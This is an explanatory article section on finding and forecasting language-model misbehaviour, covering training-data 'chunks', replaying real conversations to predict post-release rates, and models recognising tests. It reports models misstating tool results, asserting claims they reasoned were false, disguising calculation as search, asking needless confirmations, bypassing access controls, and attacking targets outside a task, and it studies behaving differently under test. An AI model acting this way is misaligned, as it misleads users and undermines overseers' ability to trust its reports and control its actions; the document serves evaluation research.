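Models can also misbehave on inputs that closely resemble their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces some failures to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or "chunks". Each dataset teaches one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests, but it may also contain unintended patterns. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

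Some of the resulting errors are self-contradictory. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the question triggered the error. Small changes in wording could remove it. The model wrongly rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but did not reject "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in any of 20. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so the team could not search it for the cause.

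To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which needs only the model's responses:

1. Describe a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. Pick up to five features from a list, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer" or "concerns physics", and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them.
3. Give the prompt to the model under test, and have another model score the response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
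4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts, and pick their features more often in the next round.

The team searched for five kinds of failure in seven models, typically trying 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds. Searches for unjustified contradictions succeeded on every model, with the failure appearing in 9% of the final prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Tülu 3, an openly published model. Because the search selected these prompts, the percentages don't estimate how often users would see the problem. When the team rephrased the prompts and sampled many responses to each, the average failure rate was generally still tens of percent, so the failures did not depend only on the original wording.

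A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. The team used it on Tülu 3 because its developers had released all of that data:

1. Have a language model list ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response, and group similar prompt features together.
2. Identify the features of the bad response that make it a failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
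3. Find the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data.
4. Count the prompt features that occur with them. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count.

In one case where a model wrote unwanted code, the suspected trigger was very formal and elaborate vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. For example, "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's post-training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

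### Removing the suspected data

TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained models to test whether the suspected data caused a failure. One of Tülu 3's datasets contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training responses deny the premise. The trained model also denied true claims of the same form, saying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

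Removing the false-invention questions reduced these wrong denials, as did adding questions about true inventions with correct answers. Removing the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the general rate of denials, so several groups of examples contributed to the problem. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so developers could correct the error without losing much of the behaviour they wanted.

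A measure based on the wording of prompts would probably rate the lightning-rod question as very close to the training data, because the nearest examples have the same form. But the correct answers to those examples are denials. Safe code caused false alarms for a similar reason in the earlier vulnerability-detection experiments, where its nearest neighbours were often vulnerable. The training data also has a narrow gap, since the 250 questions cover false claims about inventions but not true ones. An evaluator would have to know that truth is the relevant feature to notice this gap.

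Changes that seem harmless to people can also affect a model through these patterns. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics datasets. About 65% of that dataset's responses use sympy, a Python package for algebra that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to new problems without changing their meaning made the model use sympy 50% more often. It sometimes made up the package's output, and its accuracy fell.

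These tools are better at explaining failures than at forecasting how often they will occur. Reinforcement learning and other later training strengthened some of the accidental patterns and weakened others, and the team found no simple way to predict which. The patterns persisted in larger versions of Tülu 3. Adding text before the prompt usually weakened them, and Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures that SURF found. A developer who tests only isolated prompts may therefore overestimate how often these failures occur in a finished product.

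### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid having to measure distance if they can test a model on inputs like those it will receive in use. OpenAI does this by replaying recent conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Choose random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
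2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have another model check the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look for new kinds.
4. Use the share of responses that show each kind as the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare.

The team studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. It finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release, because it improved the simulation first. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

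| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Producing disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating something as true despite reasoning that it is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

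The method correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for a behaviour the team calls "calculator hacking", which it predicted would become rarer. The behaviour instead became about three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast.

Across 60 forecasts for the three models, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 10 cases would typically mean about 7 or 15 actual cases.

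The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's observed rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

A more demanding test is whether the simulation forecasts better than assuming that nothing will change. It did so for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average, under the scoring rule Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecasts were closer in 8 of 11 cases. That comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change.

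The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For changes of at least that size across all the releases studied, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that previously caused misbehaviour, and they cover only disallowed content. On the 13 such changes where both methods were available, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

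### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions the model runs in. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release.

To measure the error from an unrealistic environment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again, in simulation, to its own users' conversations. The conversations were the same kind as in real use, so any difference in misbehaviour rates had to come mainly from the simulation. To measure the error from changed conversations, they compared these simulated responses with GPT-5.4's simulated responses to GPT-5.2's users. The model and environment were the same, so only the conversations differed.

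The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the problem arose mainly because the simulation generated responses through a different system from the one that served ChatGPT's users, and has since corrected this. The two kinds of error can partly cancel each other, so a forecast may be accurate even if the simulation is not.

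A model that uses tools takes their replies as input, so a simulation with realistic user messages but unrealistic search results still differs from deployment. Tools are hard to simulate because files and websites change, and developers can't safely let an untested model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' replies in coding tasks. When the imitating model had no extra information, a judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulation for the real work only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

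The error from changed conversations was small for successive models that people used in similar ways, but it might be much larger for a model with new abilities or tools. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week, and the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change between models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

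WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, resembles the deployment data less than recent private conversations do. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the private conversations. The difference supports the idea that forecasts are better when test inputs resemble deployment inputs. The WildChat result also shows that outside researchers can make rough forecasts without a company's private data.

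Replaying conversations can reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later found that its search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have detected it before release. But the method can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous behaviour.

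### When a model recognises a test

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour often differ from normal use in ways that a model can detect. A model that can tell tests from real conversations is in effect a domain classifier, and the features it relies on may have nothing to do with the behaviour under test. If the model behaves better when it classifies a conversation as a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in deployment.

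Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. When they asked it to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but about 5% of those from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also labelled about 5% of the replayed conversations as tests, so it apparently could not tell them from real ones.

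A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The team therefore checked how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned, without prompting, that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). This happened in 1.2–26.8% of responses in two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of responses in real use. Such reasoning was also more likely to affect the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in the replayed conversations.

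A later model was more likely to recognise replayed tasks as possible tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Seriously misaligned actions, such as bypassing access controls without permission, occurred in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The original work was done by a mixture of models, so the gap between the simulated and original tasks may partly reflect differences between models.

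This awareness probably does not explain most of Astra's improvement. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so excluding these tasks may not remove the whole effect.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. The model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

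Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that seemed to allow internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test exaggerates the danger in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.
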